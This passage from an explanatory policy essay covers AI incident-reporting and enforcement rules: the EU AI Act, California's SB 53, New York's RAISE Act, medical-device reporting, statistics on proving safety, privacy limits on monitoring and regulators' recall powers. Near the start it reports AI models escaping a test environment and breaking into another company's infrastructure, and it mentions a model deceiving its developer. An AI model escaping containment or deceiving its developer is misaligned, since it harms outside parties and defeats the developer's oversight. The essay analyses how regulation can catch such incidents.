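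| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Article 2 may be an obstacle because it excludes research and testing before a system or model goes on the market. A company might therefore argue that it has no duty to report an escape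 by an unreleased model, even if the escape does as much damage to an outsider as one by a released model would.

California's definition could miss such an incident too. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, the first three categories probably don't apply, and the fourth applies only if the model deceives the developer. A drafter who wants early warnings should include escapes that cause no injury, since they give everyone a chance to fix the problem before a later escape hurts someone.

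Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices in response. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first real test of the rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open this month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

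### The experience with medical devices

Regulators have collected reports of problems with medical devices for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the problem calls for urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. EU law gives device manufacturers 15 days in ordinary cases, ten after a death and two for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act largely repeats this EU timetable, so the device industry already knows it.

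For AI systems that are medical devices, the AI Act requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights. If a hospital's triage tool misses a bleed and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the device rules. If the tool works badly for patients of one ethnic group, the manufacturer may also have to report that under the AI Act.

Under-reporting is the main weakness of these systems. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Only manufacturers had to report at the time, and Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, so today's rate may differ. But reporting still depends on someone noticing that the device, rather than the illness or a colleague, caused the problem. This can be especially hard with AI, because a bleed that the software missed looks much like one that was difficult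 to see.

The reports that do arrive are often uninformative. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108, but another 148 contained too little information to tell. A report form with fields for the software version, the input, the output and what the clinician did next would help.

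*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve actual harm. This suggests that a monitoring plan should cover how people use a system as well as its accuracy, although harmless events may be less likely to be reported when the user was at fault.

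### How much use proves that a system is safe

Suppose a hospital hears of no serious incident after using its triage tool on 10,000 scans. What does that prove? If each use has the same small chance *p* of causing an incident, and uses are independent, the chance of no incident in *n* uses is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, and is lower still if *p* is higher than 3/*n*. So if there are no incidents in *n* uses, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean scans, the hospital can say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 3,333.

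Showing that incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses requires 300,000 uses without an incident. A hospital that uses the software on 20,000 head scans a year would need 15 years to reach that number, and the provider would have replaced the software many times by then. If 50 such hospitals pooled their records, they would have enough scans in under four months. This is a good reason to make the provider collect the data, since no single deployer has enough.

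The calculation assumes that somebody reports every incident. If only one in ten reaches the provider, the chance of a *reported* incident is *p*/10 per use, so the provider needs 3 million uses without a report, which would take the 50 hospitals three years. At a reporting rate of 1%, it would take them 30 years. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody has measured how often people report incidents.

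An auditor can estimate the reporting rate from minor failures, which are common enough to count. Suppose a random sample of cases contains 40 failures, of which staff had reported four. The estimate is 10%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The number of uses needed would then range from a little over one million to about ten million. Staff may also report serious incidents more or less often than minor ones, so the estimate is only a guide.

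If an update changes how the software behaves, the old version's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. A provider should record which version was used each time and should not combine results across versions unless it has good reason to think the versions make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Private conversations and downloaded models

Monitoring can require companies to look at what people type into a chatbot or upload to an image generator. Consider the generator that receives 100 million lawful requests a year and lets 100 unlawful images through. The company adds a second detector, which finds 90 of those images and wrongly flags one lawful request in 10,000. Its staff would have to review about 10,000 lawful pictures, or roughly 111 for each unlawful one. Many would be the kind people least want a stranger to see, such as medical photographs or pictures of children at the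 beach.

This objection is a reason to limit monitoring rather than abandon it. The company could start with complaints from people in the pictures, open other material only when several automatic checks flag it, and delete it soon after review. It could send authorities totals instead of conversations. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, any tracking of misuse has to comply fully with privacy law. Article 78 also limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary. Some violations will still go undetected. That seems acceptable for the sake of privacy when the system is an ordinary chatbot, but a legislature might reasonably decide otherwise for instructions on biological weapons.

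The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use downloaded copies, but others sometimes can. A company that builds an app on the model can monitor the app, a hosting service can see which modified versions people download, and hotlines can trace images that appear online. None of these methods can detect misuse by a careful user on a private computer. A developer who expects severe misuse therefore has to do more before release, perhaps by offering the model through its own servers for some months and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring. This delay would slow down researchers and small companies that rely on open models, so it makes most sense for the most capable models.

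### Harms that no single case reveals

Incident reports work best when something obvious goes wrong. They are less likely to reveal that loan-scoring software penalizes applicants from one district, because individual applicants, loan officers and banks may not notice the pattern.

Suppose the software refuses 25% of applicants from the district but only 15% of comparable applicants elsewhere. A bank with 20 applicants from the district would expect three refusals and see five. Chance alone would produce at least five about one time in six, so the bank has little reason to worry. If ten banks pool their figures, they have 200 applicants and 50 refusals where they expected 30. Chance would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 times. The pooled result justifies an investigation, but it doesn't prove discrimination, since the comparison may have left out something that affects repayment.

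To check for discrimination based on ethnicity or health, a company may need sensitive data about applicants. The Omnibus made this easier through a new Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be sufficient. They must restrict access to the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and not share it with other parties. A bank therefore can't send the vendor a list of applicants' ethnic origins. It could do the comparison itself and send only totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from them.

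Biewer and colleagues propose another method, a monitor that checks each decision as the system makes it. The idea is that similar people should get similar results. If *P*(*i*) is the score for applicant *i*, the rule for any altered application *i′* is:

distance between *P*(*i*) and *P*(*i′*) ≤ *f*(distance between *i* and *i′*)

The function *f* sets how much the score may change for a given change in the application. Suppose an applicant scores 540. The monitor keeps the income, debts and payment history the same, changes the postcode to a neighbouring one, and gets 575. If *f* allows only ten points for that change, the monitor flags the case for a human overseer. It can flag the first applicant from the district and doesn't need to wait until 200 have applied.

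The hard part is deciding which applications count as similar. If somebody treats a change of postcode as a large difference, the same 35-point difference may be acceptable and the monitor raises no alert. Defining similarity is a moral and legal decision as much as a technical one, so the vendor should have to write down its definition and defend it.

### Authorities with too few staff

Reports are useful only if somebody can act on them. Suppose a national authority receives 2,000 reports a year and each takes one investigator five working days to investigate properly. If investigators work 220 days a year, the authority would need about 45 of them. With ten, it could investigate only 440 reports and would have to choose carefully which ones. Several laws may also require reports on the same event. For example, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that makers of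 digital products have had to report severe security incidents under another EU law since 11 September 2026.

Article 70 requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments must review this every year and report to the Commission on resources every two years. The Omnibus adds that the AI Office must have adequate resources, and lets it appoint outside experts and recover enforcement costs from operators that break the rules. These provisions help, but the AI Office can recover costs only after it has done the work, and requiring authorities to have enough experts doesn't increase the number available to hire.

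Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check the claims of general-purpose model providers, because the most demanding duties on these models depend on what the providers declare. An authority that can't check these claims may learn mostly about honest companies and penalise them for their honesty. A sensible regulator would treat a prompt report more leniently than a concealed incident and have its inspectors spend some of their time on companies that report nothing.

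### What a regulator can order

Once an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 sets out what happens:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. For a high-risk system it can demand the training and testing data, and the source code if other checks prove insufficient.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
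3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority itself restricts or bans the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. Other countries and the Commission can object within three months. If nobody does, the measure stands and other countries must take suitable steps too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months.

For breaches of Article 5, including the new output bans, the last two periods fall to 30 and 60 days. Thirty days is still slow for a product that makes 190 sexualised images a minute, but the national measure can take effect while the others consider it.

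The possible orders differ in how much they disrupt people who already use the system:

| Order | Meaning | Example for credit-scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The company fixes the fault | The vendor removes the penalty on the district |
| Restriction | The company may supply the system only within limits | Banks may not buy it to score self-employed people |
| Withdrawal | Nobody may supply further copies | No new bank can buy it |
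| Recall | Existing users return it or lose the use of it | Every bank switches it off |

Recalling software that runs on the vendor's servers is technically simple, but a bank that receives 400 applications a day then needs people to read them. An authority might therefore start by restricting the system to cases where it works well. Under Article 82, the authority can also act against a system that presents a risk even if it follows a standard and meets every requirement.

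The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company that earns €365 million a year, the maximum is €50,000 a day. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask providers of general-purpose models to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure and financial penalties, and neither gives a state regulator a comparable power to recall a model.

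A recall can't retrieve open weights from private computers, although withdrawal can stop the developer from offering more copies. Correcting the credit software doesn't help the people it has already refused, and Article 79 doesn't expressly require anyone to find them. A drafter could add a duty to identify the affected decisions, tell the applicants and review their files again, but this is possible only if the bank still has the records.
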